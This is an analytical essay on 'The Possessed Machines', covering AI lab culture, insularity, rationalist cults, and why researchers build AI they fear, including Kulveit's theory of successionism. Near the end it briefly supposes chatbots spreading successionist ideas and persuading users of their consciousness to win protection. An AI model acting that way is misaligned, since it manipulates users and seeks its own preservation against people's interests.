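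Shigalyov gets a rougher reception in *Demons* than in "The Possessed Machines", which describes a group that listens with fascination and horror and can't quite refute him. In the novel, most of the group laugh at first. Shigalyov needs ten evenings to explain his system, one for each chapter, and doesn't get beyond his opening remarks, so hardly anyone in the room has heard the argument they supposedly can't refute. A lame schoolteacher who has read the book vouches for its logic. Shigalyov's sister, the hostess, says she has long been suspicious of a man who doesn't know what to do with people and so enslaves nine-tenths of them. The commenter takes more or less the same view of proofs that 1 = 0. Shigalyov has also told the group by then that his conclusion contradicts the idea he began with, a result that would lead a mathematician to give up the starting assumption.

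### Is calm a symptom?

"The Possessed Machines" is just as suspicious of calmness about human extinction. It argues that some of the people who speak most calmly about it have become numb rather than wise, because they have looked into the abyss for so long that they no longer see it.

*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* answers this the same way it answers the attack on pivotal acts: even if the calm people are numb, their arguments may be right. A forecast that AI will probably kill everyone is as good as the evidence for it, whatever the forecaster feels. The objector also likes equanimity and unflinching analysis, and sees no reason why a person can't combine them with moral feeling. The objector thinks it's a good question what the correct emotional response to possible extinction would be, but that "genuine moral engagement" sounds nice and doesn't do much to answer it.

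A commenter there tried to put the other side's case, without entirely believing it. People have many motives, most of them self-serving. If compassion isn't guiding someone's reasoning, then some other motive is, and it will bend the argument to suit itself. Arguments about moral questions are complicated enough that a bent one can still seem sound, so its seeming sound isn't a sufficient reason to trust it. (The same commenter thought the essay's author was wrong about the rationalists, who in the commenter's view clearly do engage with emotional and moral realities.)

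This is a fair reason to be careful with arguments that a reader has to take partly on trust, but it applies to everybody, because fear and the pleasure of being the one who warned people also distort arguments. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the essay's author belonged to a group "possessed" by doom, and another thought the pessimists looked more fervent than the relatively normal people in the labs.

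Tone is also a poor guide to whether someone means what they say. In the LessWrong discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI, wrote that he more or less held several opinions that "The Possessed Machines" describes as unthinkable in the industry, including that AI development should stop. He qualified this carefully, and another commenter replied that the long string of hedges was exactly what the essay criticizes, beliefs that were "intellectualised but not internalised". When Kokotajlo asked what he should be doing differently, the commenter backed down, explaining that the remark was about the habit of hedging and that Kokotajlo had acted bravely on his convictions by leaving when he did.

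The commenter had a better point about false precision, which doesn't depend on claims about anyone's emotions. If nobody really understands how AI will develop, detailed arguments about the slope of a curve can make the process look more controlled than it is. Kokotajlo agreed that forecasters should avoid giving that impression, but he proposed continuing the research with prominent disclaimers.

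According to the essay, nobody at a lab says openly that the work could kill everyone. That claim became hard to maintain after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, reports that Coxon publicly said almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI believes it could, and sees a decent chance of it happening by the end of the decade. Merchant himself is sure that AI will not exterminate the human race, and thinks what the technology companies are already doing is bad enough. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's description of his colleagues. If they are right, people in the labs can say that their work could kill everyone and still carry on with it. Stavrogin could do that, but so could someone who is frightened or who honestly believes that a worse company would take over.

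### Damaged people, bad meetings or sheer momentum

What anyone should do about all this depends on what is causing it, and the essay contains three different explanations.

"The Possessed Machines" gives its most explicit diagnosis in chapter 18, "What Is to Be Done?" It argues that the core problem is that many of the key decision-makers are "damaged in ways that disqualify them from making these decisions wisely". Something has failed, it says, in "the channels that connect knowledge to action", so that abstract truths no longer feel binding. It grants that alignment techniques are inadequate, the incentives are wrong and governance is weak, but considers none of these the core problem.

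Taken literally, this diagnosis would require boards to replace some founders with leaders who still react to the thought of mass death as most people do. But someone would have to decide who is damaged, and a calm manner is poor evidence of that. If years of thinking about extinction cause the numbness, the replacements may go numb too.

"The Possessed Machines" proposes a "spiritual" remedy. The author isn't religious or recommending religion, but thinks that more ideology, better coordination and more intelligence cannot heal a fault of this kind. The essay is vague about what would. One sympathetic reader took the idea to be a change of emotional frame, like calming a suicidal person and showing that there is a way out instead of refuting the person's reasons for jumping. That is sensible with one person, but it is harder to imagine who would do it for the staff of several competing companies,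 or how anyone could tell that it had worked. *Demons* isn't encouraging either, because when Shatov, who speaks for faith in the novel, tells his wife that he is preaching God, she replies that he doesn't believe in God himself.

"The Possessed Machines" also gives a quite different explanation, based on meetings its author claims to have attended, where everyone knew that a proposed deployment was risky and no one was willing to be the person who stopped it. Objecting had immediate social consequences, while the harm from going along was uncertain and spread over many people. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be damaged, since they could all feel the danger keenly and each be waiting for somebody else to speak.

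Dostoevsky describes a similar meeting at a name-day party, where the guests vote on whether they are holding a meeting. A schoolboy who is in favour keeps his hand down because the hostess has kept hers down. Verkhovensky then asks whether they would rather cross the marsh at a snail's pace or at full steam, and most call for full steam. A major admits that he would prefer something more humane, but "as all are on the other side, I go with all the rest".

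If the meeting is the problem, the remedy is a better procedure. One LessWrong reader suggested that labs should write down in advance how to halt a project and who can do it, and should pay a team to interview staff anonymously and make the strongest case for stopping. The major might well have used a rule like that, but Verkhovensky would have looked for a way around it.

Elsewhere, especially in chapters 11 and 28, "The Possessed Machines" describes a system in which ideas and intentions matter little. The industry is driven by "the spirit of acceleration itself", a push for more and faster that has no end point. If that is right, a lab that replaced its leaders would soon behave much as before, and a lab that halted a project would be overtaken by its rivals. Only something that slowed all the labs together would help, such as a law or an agreement between governments. It would also hardly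 matter whether the people in charge resembled Stavrogin, which is an odd position for an essay built on his character.

The explanations can fit together. Competition might favour leaders who aren't slowed down by the thought of catastrophe, and such leaders might run meetings where nobody objects. But in chapter 18 the author ranks damaged people first among the causes, and other parts of the essay don't support that ranking. The author also writes that destruction comes "from the best as well as the worst". Dostoevsky would have agreed. He was sent to Siberia for joining a radical circle as a young man, and he later suggested that he too could have become a follower of someone like Nechayev. In *Demons* he wanted to show how "even the purest of hearts" could be drawn into a monstrous crime.

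A lab could get some evidence about which explanation is right by adopting a strong halt rule while keeping the same staff. If the problem is the meetings, people should start using the rule and some launches should be delayed. If the problem is that the staff are damaged, nobody would care enough to use it. If the problem is acceleration, the lab might use the rule once or twice, fall behind its rivals, and then quietly weaken it.

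## Do the AI labs share one culture?

Researchers at the leading AI labs share much of a social world, as people who work there confirm. It is less clear whether they also share opinions. The answer affects how seriously to take the meetings in "The Possessed Machines" where nobody objects to a risky deployment. An employee who annoys one company can usually go to a rival, but changing jobs doesn't help much if the same circle of friends and colleagues spans all the companies. The essay describes the industry that way, though its author's claim to have worked at a lab is unverified.

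### The uniparty claim

The author calls AI research "a single social organism that happens to be distributed across multiple corporate hosts" and illustrates this with relationships between unnamed people. A researcher at OpenAI dated a researcher at Anthropic after the two met at a party given by someone who has since left DeepMind for a small alignment nonprofit. Researchers at Google and Meta were roommates in graduate school and still share a house. One lab's chief executive sat on a nonprofit board with another lab's chief scientist. The author doesn't consider this corrupt, because small, specialised communities generally work this way. But people who move between companies take their assumptions with them, and the author concludes that the labs share a single culture, which the essay calls the uniparty, and that this culture outweighs loyalty to an employer.

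Its members supposedly believe that AGI is coming fairly soon, that current methods will keep improving with scale, and that technical alignment work can succeed. They value intellectual rigour, effective altruism and cosmopolitan liberalism, and they disapprove of excessive pessimism, calls for regulation and anything resembling Luddism. The author thinks they also assume, but rarely say, that their abilities qualify them to make decisions for humanity. That would explain why they tolerate so much risk, since leaving AI to less capable people would seem even worse.

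The claim is easiest to test where the author lists four opinions that nobody inside can hold:

1. AI development should stop entirely.
2. The risks are so severe that no level of benefit justifies them.
3. The people currently working on AI are not the right people to make these decisions.
4. Traditional political processes might be better equipped to govern AI than the research community's informal governance.

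According to the author, nobody forbids these opinions. Someone who voices one gets a raised eyebrow or an awkward silence, and may not be invited to the next dinner party. People learn from this which thoughts would mark them as outsiders.

Another part of the essay makes it hard to take "cannot hold" literally. According to the essay, every major lab has researchers who have grown uneasy about their work but feel trapped by their careers, friends and stock options. It compares them to Shatov, whose former comrades murder him for wanting to leave. If that is right, some insiders presumably do hold the excluded opinions, or something close to them, and keep quiet. "Cannot hold" makes more sense as a claim about what people can say, but that claim is harder to check, because silent doubters would sound much like believers.

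The agreement could come from self-selection as well as friendship, because people who think nobody should build AGI rarely apply to a company that exists to build it. To show that the parties and group houses matter, a critic would have to find people who changed their minds after joining, or who stopped saying things they used to say.

### What people at the labs replied

In the LessWrong discussion of L Rudolf L's summary, several people with experience of the labs compared the essay with what they had seen. One commenter, writing from experience of OpenAI, confirmed much of it, saying that people move between labs all the time, information flows freely, and nobody really sees the people at rival labs as enemies, though everyone wants their own lab to win.

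The same commenter denied that effective altruism is a major value of this culture. They thought the essay had left out an important value, at least at OpenAI: a strong preference for experiments over philosophical argument. If that's right, OpenAI is unlikely to have many Kirillovs, since a Kirillov must trust a philosophical argument above everything else. Another commenter found the emphasis on effective altruism so unlike their own experience that they doubted the author had worked at an AI company.

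The OpenAI commenter also wrote that the staff who make models more capable are "pretty socially distinct" from the safety staff, and that the two groups mostly go to different parties and live in different apartments. This is probably the most damaging reply to the uniparty claim, because it suggests that the author has mistaken one social circle for the whole industry. Several of the essay's own examples involve safety people, such as the person who runs the alignment nonprofit and a safety lead who attended a summer programme at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A safety researcher at OpenAI may well have more in common with a safety researcher at Anthropic than with OpenAI's capabilities engineers. There would then be at least two cultures, each spanning the labs, and the people who decide on releases might belong to either or neither. Their opinions matter most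 for the shared errors that make a bad release more likely, and the discussion contains little about them.

The commenter had received "a lot of pushback" for arguing that AGI might be more than three years away and that it would be good to develop capabilities more slowly. Some people would presumably dislike this enough to avoid the conversation. But the commenter didn't find the opinions unthinkable and thought colleagues treated them like any other disagreement, though a reputation for joking might have given the commenter more freedom to dissent. A critic could fairly answer that losing some conversations is the kind of penalty the essay describes, but it is a mild one, and the commenter has evidently kept arguing.

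The same person thought that stock heavily motivates people, but that money doesn't easily explain the actions of a sizeable number of them, especially senior people. Unlike friendship, owning stock in one company gives an employee a reason to want that company to win, which should make the labs' cultures diverge.

A second employee, at an unnamed lab, went through the four opinions in order. On the first, they said they would probably push a button that magically stopped AI development for ten years, might push one that stopped it for a hundred, and probably wouldn't push one that stopped it for ever, though none of these would be their ideal policy. They agreed "absolutely" with the third, adding that many specific alternative decision-makers would be worse. They thought the fourth was probably true, depending on its exact meaning, and saw other reasons to leave such decisions to legitimate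 governments even if governments were no more competent.

The employee rejected only the second opinion, because it conflicts with a standard assumption in decision theory, the continuity axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this axiom, if outcome *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, there is some probability *p* at which a gamble with chance *p* of *A* and chance 1 − *p* of *C* is exactly as good as getting *B* for certain. If *A* is a wonderful future, *B* is life as it is now and *C* is extinction, then a small enough chance of extinction is worth taking for the wonderful future. Anyone who thinks no benefit could ever justify the risk has to give up the axiom. But someone who accepts it can still think the actual risk is far too high for any benefit AI is likely to bring, and the essay's wording doesn't distinguish the two positions. This employee was very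 cautious about adding risk.

The employee didn't think these opinions were particularly rare among coworkers, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently published similar ones. The company's constitution for its model Claude acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure". It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists AI companies among those who might seize power and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

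Anthropic's chief executive has published something like this thought, so it is hard to call it unthinkable. But neither text concludes that Anthropic should stop or hand its decisions to someone else. A reader could accept both texts in full and still think AI is safer with Anthropic than with less careful people, which is close to the premise the essay's author attributes to the whole industry. The texts are evidence that insiders can voice such doubts, but they don't show whether the doubts affect what anyone does.

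### Where the uniparty might end

Kokotajlo agreed with more of the essay. He thought the uniparty was a fairly accurate description of the frontier labs, with exceptions, and that it also covered lab employees who think of themselves as AI safety people. He thought it was wrong about independent groups such as MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Futures Project (where he does his own forecasting) and most of the organisations at Constellation, a shared workspace for the safety community. Another commenter replied that some of the Constellation groups are quite entangled with Anthropic, which sends people to work there and takes people from them. This commenter considered Anthropic the cultural core of the uniparty.

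Kokotajlo argued that the author was wrong to list EA as a common trait, because it is becoming less common even in AI safety and certainly isn't common in the companies. He proposed defining the uniparty as the people for whom the four opinions really are unthinkable, and guessed that this definition fits Anthropic somewhat less well than OpenAI.

His definition is clearer than the essay's, but it makes the employees' replies direct counterexamples. The commenter who called Anthropic the core used a different test and told Kokotajlo that he was obviously not in the uniparty because he had left OpenAI at great financial cost. Under that test, nobody who acts on a forbidden opinion can be a counterexample, because acting on it ends their membership.

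These replies come from only a few people, who are probably unusual. The second employee admitted to being much closer to LessWrong's way of thinking than most lab staff. Employees who couldn't voice these opinions wouldn't have posted them on a public forum, and those who had never thought about the matter wouldn't have joined the discussion. The replies do refute the strictest reading of the claim, since a single counterexample is enough for that. Finding out how common such opinions are would require asking people who didn't volunteer.

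### Studies of the wider community

The ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues is more systematic than the essay, but it covers the AI safety community, not the labs. Its standard for calling a group one community is also stricter, since a group of friends wouldn't qualify unless they shared methods of producing knowledge.

The four channels the researchers examined have different roles. Web forums and career advice bring people in and direct them towards particular jobs. Forecasts of AI progress give them common expectations about how much time is left. Research papers turn the worry about extinction into technical problems engineers can work on. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community considers important. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a say in debates well beyond its own forums.

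These channels, unlike the parties and group houses in the essay, let a culture spread between people who have never met. But forums and papers are better evidence of what a community teaches than of what its members believe, since a person can read LessWrong regularly and disagree with most of it. A parallel project by Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton looked instead at the work practices of people in alignment. A talk announced by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, presented both projects while they were still in progress.

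Policy critics took up the ethnography. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, uses it to describe the culture behind much of today's AI research and policymaking. In the short LessWrong exchange about the ethnography, nobody disputed the finding, perhaps because the commenters already knew that they shared forums, funders and ideas. They didn't discuss the paper's main argument, that such practices affect which claims about AI people accept.

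The largest quantitative study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), concerns the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and labelled each author according to their papers. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

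Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. By their figures, about half would if people chose co-authors without regard to field. The two fields were also further apart in the co-authorship network than they would be by chance. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

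But the method probably exaggerates the gap, because it takes the labels from the same papers as the links. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper both connects them and makes each look more like a safety researcher, so co-authors resemble each other partly because of how they were labeled. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the comparison but not from the real figure. Also, 51% of the authors on the map had matched keywords from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate groups.

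Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But shuffling the field labels only lowers that figure to 52.9%, so most of this concentration would appear between any two groups in a network with a few very prolific authors.

The division may not come from social exclusion either. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. People who disagree this much might not want to write papers together even if they mixed socially. The study also sorts authors by subject, not employer, so it can't show whether researchers at OpenAI resemble those at Anthropic.

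No one seems to have published a survey of staff opinions across several labs. The 2026 interviews on automating AI research included at least seven scientists at frontier companies, too few to compare one company with another. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people in the field about the community's big mistakes, and its interviewer asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. But those conversations ended in February 2024, and they weren't a survey of the labs.

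A short, anonymous survey could ask lab employees whether they would support a ten-year halt if every other company stopped too, what share of their colleagues they think would support it, and whether they have ever shared their own view at work. If 40% supported a halt and the typical guess was 5%, that would strongly support the essay's account of silence. If 5% supported it and people guessed 5%, the labs would have a shared opinion but no hidden dissent. If the answers varied widely from one lab to the next, that would be strong evidence against the essay's claim that the labs form a uniparty.

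### Insularity

The more modest charge of insularity is better supported, at least for the safety community. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything gives the publication a reason to soften its criticism.

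METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a good example of how closely people in the field are connected. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving. One small network therefore includes companies, an organisation that tests their models, a government body and a funder. Transformer's sources generally thought people handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report may be writing about a former colleague or a friend's employer.

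Insularity has advantages in a field that moves this fast. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual academic venues, one reason he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

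That is efficient if the right people are already included. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability sometimes reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of one kind of interpretability on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. This is a fairly specific example of one lab's tastes spreading through a field. But Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of the same research, so the labs can also choose different directions.

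*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a small pilot. Nine openly discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This is weak evidence that alignment researchers readily admit doubts but don't invite outsiders to check their work, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Also, only one person coded the papers, and the pilot didn't compare them with ordinary AI research, which might have scored just as badly.

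Some of the silence inside the companies comes from publication review rather than social pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned how a paper would look. He said this influences which projects people are willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing the downsides. If other labs have similar reviews, their staff will sound alike in public whatever they think in private. A company can also change its publication rules much more easily than its employees' friendships, so the remedy would be different.

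### The rationalist groups that went wrong

Some critics go further and compare the culture around AI to a cult. The best evidence on that comparison comes from the worst cases in the rationalist community. For the article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, Brennan interviewed ten people with connections to such groups, as well as people who knew the community's early days. Brennan is a rationalist with personal ties to some of the interviewees, who included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties got people to talk who might have refused an outsider, but they also made Brennan a less detached observer.

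The rationalist community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The best known, the Zizians, have links to six violent deaths. Leverage Research, which set out to build a complete theory of psychology, ended with factions fighting through occult rituals. Brennan describes the rest of the community as remarkably functional. She also reports one interviewee's suggestion that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting.

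Many scholars of cults treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, threats and a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in these groups the beliefs mattered more. The Zizians argued seriously and coherently for years for an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened, and then they acted on it. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire a willingness to break rules in pursuit of a goal. This combination helped them respond early to covid and to the risks of AI, but it becomes dangerous when the idea is wrong, and more so when someone has adopted the idea from a person who only seems to have thought about it a lot.

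Isolation made bad ideas harder to correct. Leverage's researchers lived, worked, socialised and dated within the group, which handled their mail. Research teams kept their work secret from each other. Some members couldn't easily leave because they were poor, ill or estranged from their families. One interviewee judged whether a project had become a cult by whether "you leave both the office and the house regularly".

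The most informative comparison is between Leverage's teams, which had the same employer and much the same ideas but turned out very differently. Teams with a goal in the outside world, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed more functional. The least functional teams spent hours at a time analysing one another's minds. The same pattern appeared at Benton House, an early rationalist group house whose members were also intensely committed to saving the world, but who remember learning to drive and getting programming jobs. This qualifies the interviewees' own explanation, since strange beliefs apparently did less damage to people who had something practical to do.

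By these standards, a frontier lab doesn't much resemble a cult. Its employees have code to ship and customers to satisfy, and with their skills and salaries most could find another job within weeks. Ten people's memories of small and often desperate groups are also weak evidence about companies with thousands of staff. A few of the risk factors do apply to the labs, including secrecy between teams, friendships that depend on the job, and a mission so important that ordinary objections look petty. Brennan found that such a mission could make people feel they were among the most important who had ever lived, which is also one of the premises the essay attributes to the uniparty.

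The protection that practical work offers is also limited to the beliefs it puts to an outside test. A lab learns quickly whether its new model can write working code and whether anyone will pay for it, so its staff's beliefs about those things can't drift far from the facts. Nothing comparable tests their belief that it is safer for them to build AGI than to leave it to someone else.

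## Why do people build what they fear?

Many researchers at the frontier labs expect AI to put millions of people out of work within a few years, and some think it could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. When asked why, they cite the benefits, the money, and the likelihood that a rival will build it if they don't. Some critics suspect that these reasons are partly comforting stories, which researchers believe because the work would otherwise be hard to live with. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit developed this suspicion into a theory in 2025. He thinks the same need for comfort will lead more people to become successionists, who would accept or welcome humanity's replacement by AI.

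### What the researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun began her off-the-record interviews with lab researchers as a personal project, talking to friends, acquaintances and strangers. Her question about an ordinary 17-year-old stumped libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics. They called it a scary time and didn't expect many jobs to be left. She told 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses in the next few years, whatever they think will happen after that.

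She also asked the researchers why they were building it and whether that felt dissonant. The more common answer was that the reward justifies the risk. They hoped for an end to disease, perhaps immortality, very cheap goods, and lives of leisure on a basic income. Many also believed that technology follows a fixed path, so somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. That belief makes it easy to justify staying, since they might make the result a little safer and may as well own some of it before their labour loses its value.

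*Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a New York Times essay, describes an uneasy mood at Anthropic. Employees insisted that good futures were possible but often seemed unsure whether one was likely, or whether they personally were bringing it about. Anthropic's staff have promised billions of dollars to nonprofits, many of which work to prevent AI catastrophes.

None of this shows how common each motive is. Sun spoke to more than 50 people for the essay, but they included economists and policy experts, according to her newsletter post *notes on AI, labor, and China*, and she doesn't say how many worked at labs. Her sample wasn't random, and researchers who agree to talk to a journalist may be more troubled than those who don't. Her sources were also gloomier in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she began recording. They may have been hiding their real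 fears from their employers, or exaggerating them in private to a friend. People may not know their own motives, either. Many of her sources admitted to wanting money, which is somewhat reassuring because it is the least flattering reason on the list.

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers worry less about catastrophe than about other risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk as their main worry, with similar shares in industry and universities, while 7.1% named the effect on jobs. Yet when AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how likely human extinction or a similar outcome was, the median answer was at least 5%. Both results can be right, because a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about misinformation. Neither survey reports separate results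 for the frontier labs, where the fear may well be stronger.

### Pay, hope and inevitability

For some people, the fear of job losses is a reason to join a lab. Someone who expects AI to make human labour nearly worthless will want to own part of an AI company before that happens. Sun heard this from many young workers in Silicon Valley. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people feel they won't have many more chances to make money. He said that even those who find it distasteful to profit from something that may kill everyone are often "just cogs in the machine". The financial motive explains the choices of people who fear unemployment better than those of people who fear extinction, because shares would be worthless if everyone died.

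Someone who sincerely expects AGI to end disease may think the benefits outweigh even a serious risk of extinction. Many people would accept a dangerous operation on similar terms, but they would be risking only their own lives. Some researchers probably also find the work absorbing. Sun describes Anthropic staff who work 80-hour weeks while musing about a future without work, and salary alone doesn't easily explain those hours.

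The belief that AGI will come anyway makes individuals feel much less responsible for building it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, wrote that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. But how much less responsible a researcher actually is depends on how easily someone else could replace them.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and five labs contribute equally to that risk. Each lab then accounts for two percentage points. If a lab has 2,000 technical staff, each person's equal share is one chance in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths, so being one of thousands isn't much of an excuse. But if the lab would otherwise hire someone 99% as productive, the researcher's contribution falls to about 800 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the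 comfort researchers can take comes from being replaceable. Labs have reportedly offered some researchers packages worth $100 million, presumably because they think the next candidate would be much worse, so the best-paid researchers have the weakest claim to being replaceable.

Replaceable researchers also can't take much credit for the cures, since those would have come anyway. A more consistent argument is that AGI will come regardless, but a careful researcher can make it less dangerous. That is true only if the researcher's good influence outweighs the extra speed and competition their work adds.

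Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, in which those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This doesn't show whether people adopt the belief to calm their fears. These researchers were generally less afraid, which may mean they had little fear to calm, but the belief could also have calmed them before the survey.

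### Who gets called a doomer

Sun argues that the word "doomer" puts newcomers off careful work, mainly because of its low status. Qureshi summarised the point by calling "doomer" the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where provocative start-ups attract admiration. Sun's examples of such start-ups are Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything", and Mechanize.

But Sun limits this claim to venture capitalists and start-ups. She says the stigma is weaker at the labs, where many "doomers" work, and that technical safety researchers have money, jobs and the respect of their peers. It helps that Geoffrey Hinton, who made some of the field's biggest breakthroughs, is among the loudest people warning about AI. She even thinks an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care to recruit good researchers.

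Sun worries more about policy and journalism, where people who take extinction seriously face ridicule and earn much less than they would at a lab. A friend of hers, an AI doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half the student's cohort were finishing early to take lab jobs. Sun has also seen independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. Many of them might have left even if nobody had used the word "doomer", so it is hard to separate the effect of the ridicule from that of the money.

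### Kulveit's theory

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why successionism, the belief in humanity's replacement by AI, would spread, leaving aside whether it is true. He treats ideas as memes, which people copy from one another and alter. Some memes spread because they are useful, like stopping at a red light. Others spread because they include a duty to convert people. Kulveit thinks successionism spreads mainly because it relieves tension between beliefs people already hold.

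He takes his account of tension from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and adjusts its model of the world to reduce its errors. Two parts of that model can also contradict each other. If a person can't give up either part, the error persists, and the person feels cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one does. When many people feel the same discomfort, a story that relieves it can spread quickly among them. Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort about AI:

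1. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good.
2. It is sad to imagine machines surpassing people at the things people are proud of, even if nobody dies.
3. Human extinction is dreadful to think about.
4. People want to be on the winning side, so it is uncomfortable to resist something that looks inevitable.
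5. Centuries of experience suggest that technology improves life, which conflicts with the warnings about AI.

In a story that relieved all of this, people who work on AI would be heroes and on the right side of history, and the future would be good. Kulveit mentions some popular milder justifications: it is better if the good guys develop AGI, people have to be close to the work to make it safe, and the risk isn't that high. Each provides only part of that story. People who work for the good guys can feel heroic, but they may still lose the race or build something that kills everyone. If the risk is low, the future looks bright, but the job isn't especially heroic.

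Successionism meets all three conditions. Successionists believe that they are helping to create a better kind of being, that history is heading that way, and that the end of humanity is part of a happy ending. But this is comforting only to someone who can accept the end of humanity, which most people find repugnant. That may be why successionism is, as Kulveit acknowledges, less common than the milder stories.

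Kulveit expects people to assemble the case for letting AI replace humanity from older ideas. Misanthropy and guilt about the environment suggest that humanity deserves to go. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals provide moral language that can make favouring humans over digital minds look like bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world. Other ingredients are the belief in inevitable progress, as at Mechanize, and a worship of speed and power that Kulveit traces to the Italian Futurists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen paraphrased one of their manifestos in his own. Chatbots can now spread such ideas too. A chatbot that convinces users it is conscious may gain their protection, although AI companies often instruct their chatbots to deny consciousness.

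Kulveit predicts the pressure will grow as AGI approaches and be greatest among people socially close to its development. He considers successionism false and dangerous, and hopes people who know about the process will be warier of an elegant story in which they are the hero.

### Does the need for comfort explain the belief?

Kulveit may have overrated the role of relieving tension. One LessWrong commenter suspected him of assuming that successionists share his feelings. The commenter thought most of them take progress for granted and never feel the fear or sadness that the story supposedly relieves. Another reader pointed out that people want to be the hero rather than predict that they will be. In that case, the theory describes wishful thinking and hardly needs predictive processing.

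A third thought that most people reach their views largely by reasoning about consciousness, ethics and the long-term future. Kulveit replied that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate, so its spread needs some other explanation. He also thinks its arguments are bad. He says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, and that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position. That reply depends on judging the arguments, which his essay set out not to do, and a reader who finds them convincing has less need of his theory to explain why people hold them.

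Successionists could also become a majority at the labs without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 engineers are good enough to work at a lab, and 100 of them don't mind the idea of AI replacing people. If half of those 100 take lab jobs, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the labs end up with 50 successionists and 45 others. Successionists would then be more than half the staff, even though they were only a tenth of the qualified engineers.

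The theory is also flexible enough to explain the opposite belief. According to one commenter, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that some people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they have secret, important knowledge. Another reader, who was nearly certain of doom, wondered whether that was the comfortable belief, since further bad news hardly hurts and one person's failure no longer decides anything. Richard Ngo thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and objected to psychologising opponents before answering them. He also saw the essay as a new weapon for the safety side. Kulveit accepted that he could have used several examples, and said he had some similar concerns about belief in doom.

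Even the promised donations fit the theory, because giving money away might soothe a guilty conscience, but they fit ordinary generosity equally well. The theory has to make predictions that could fail, or it only redescribes whatever people do. Its prediction about closeness to AGI could fail, although it would need a careful test. Researchers could ask applicants to the labs for their views on AI risk and succession, then ask both the hired and the rejected applicants again three years later. If the new employees had drifted towards comforting beliefs and the rejected applicants hadn't, that would support Kulveit. If the two groups had differed from the start, self-selection would be the better explanation.

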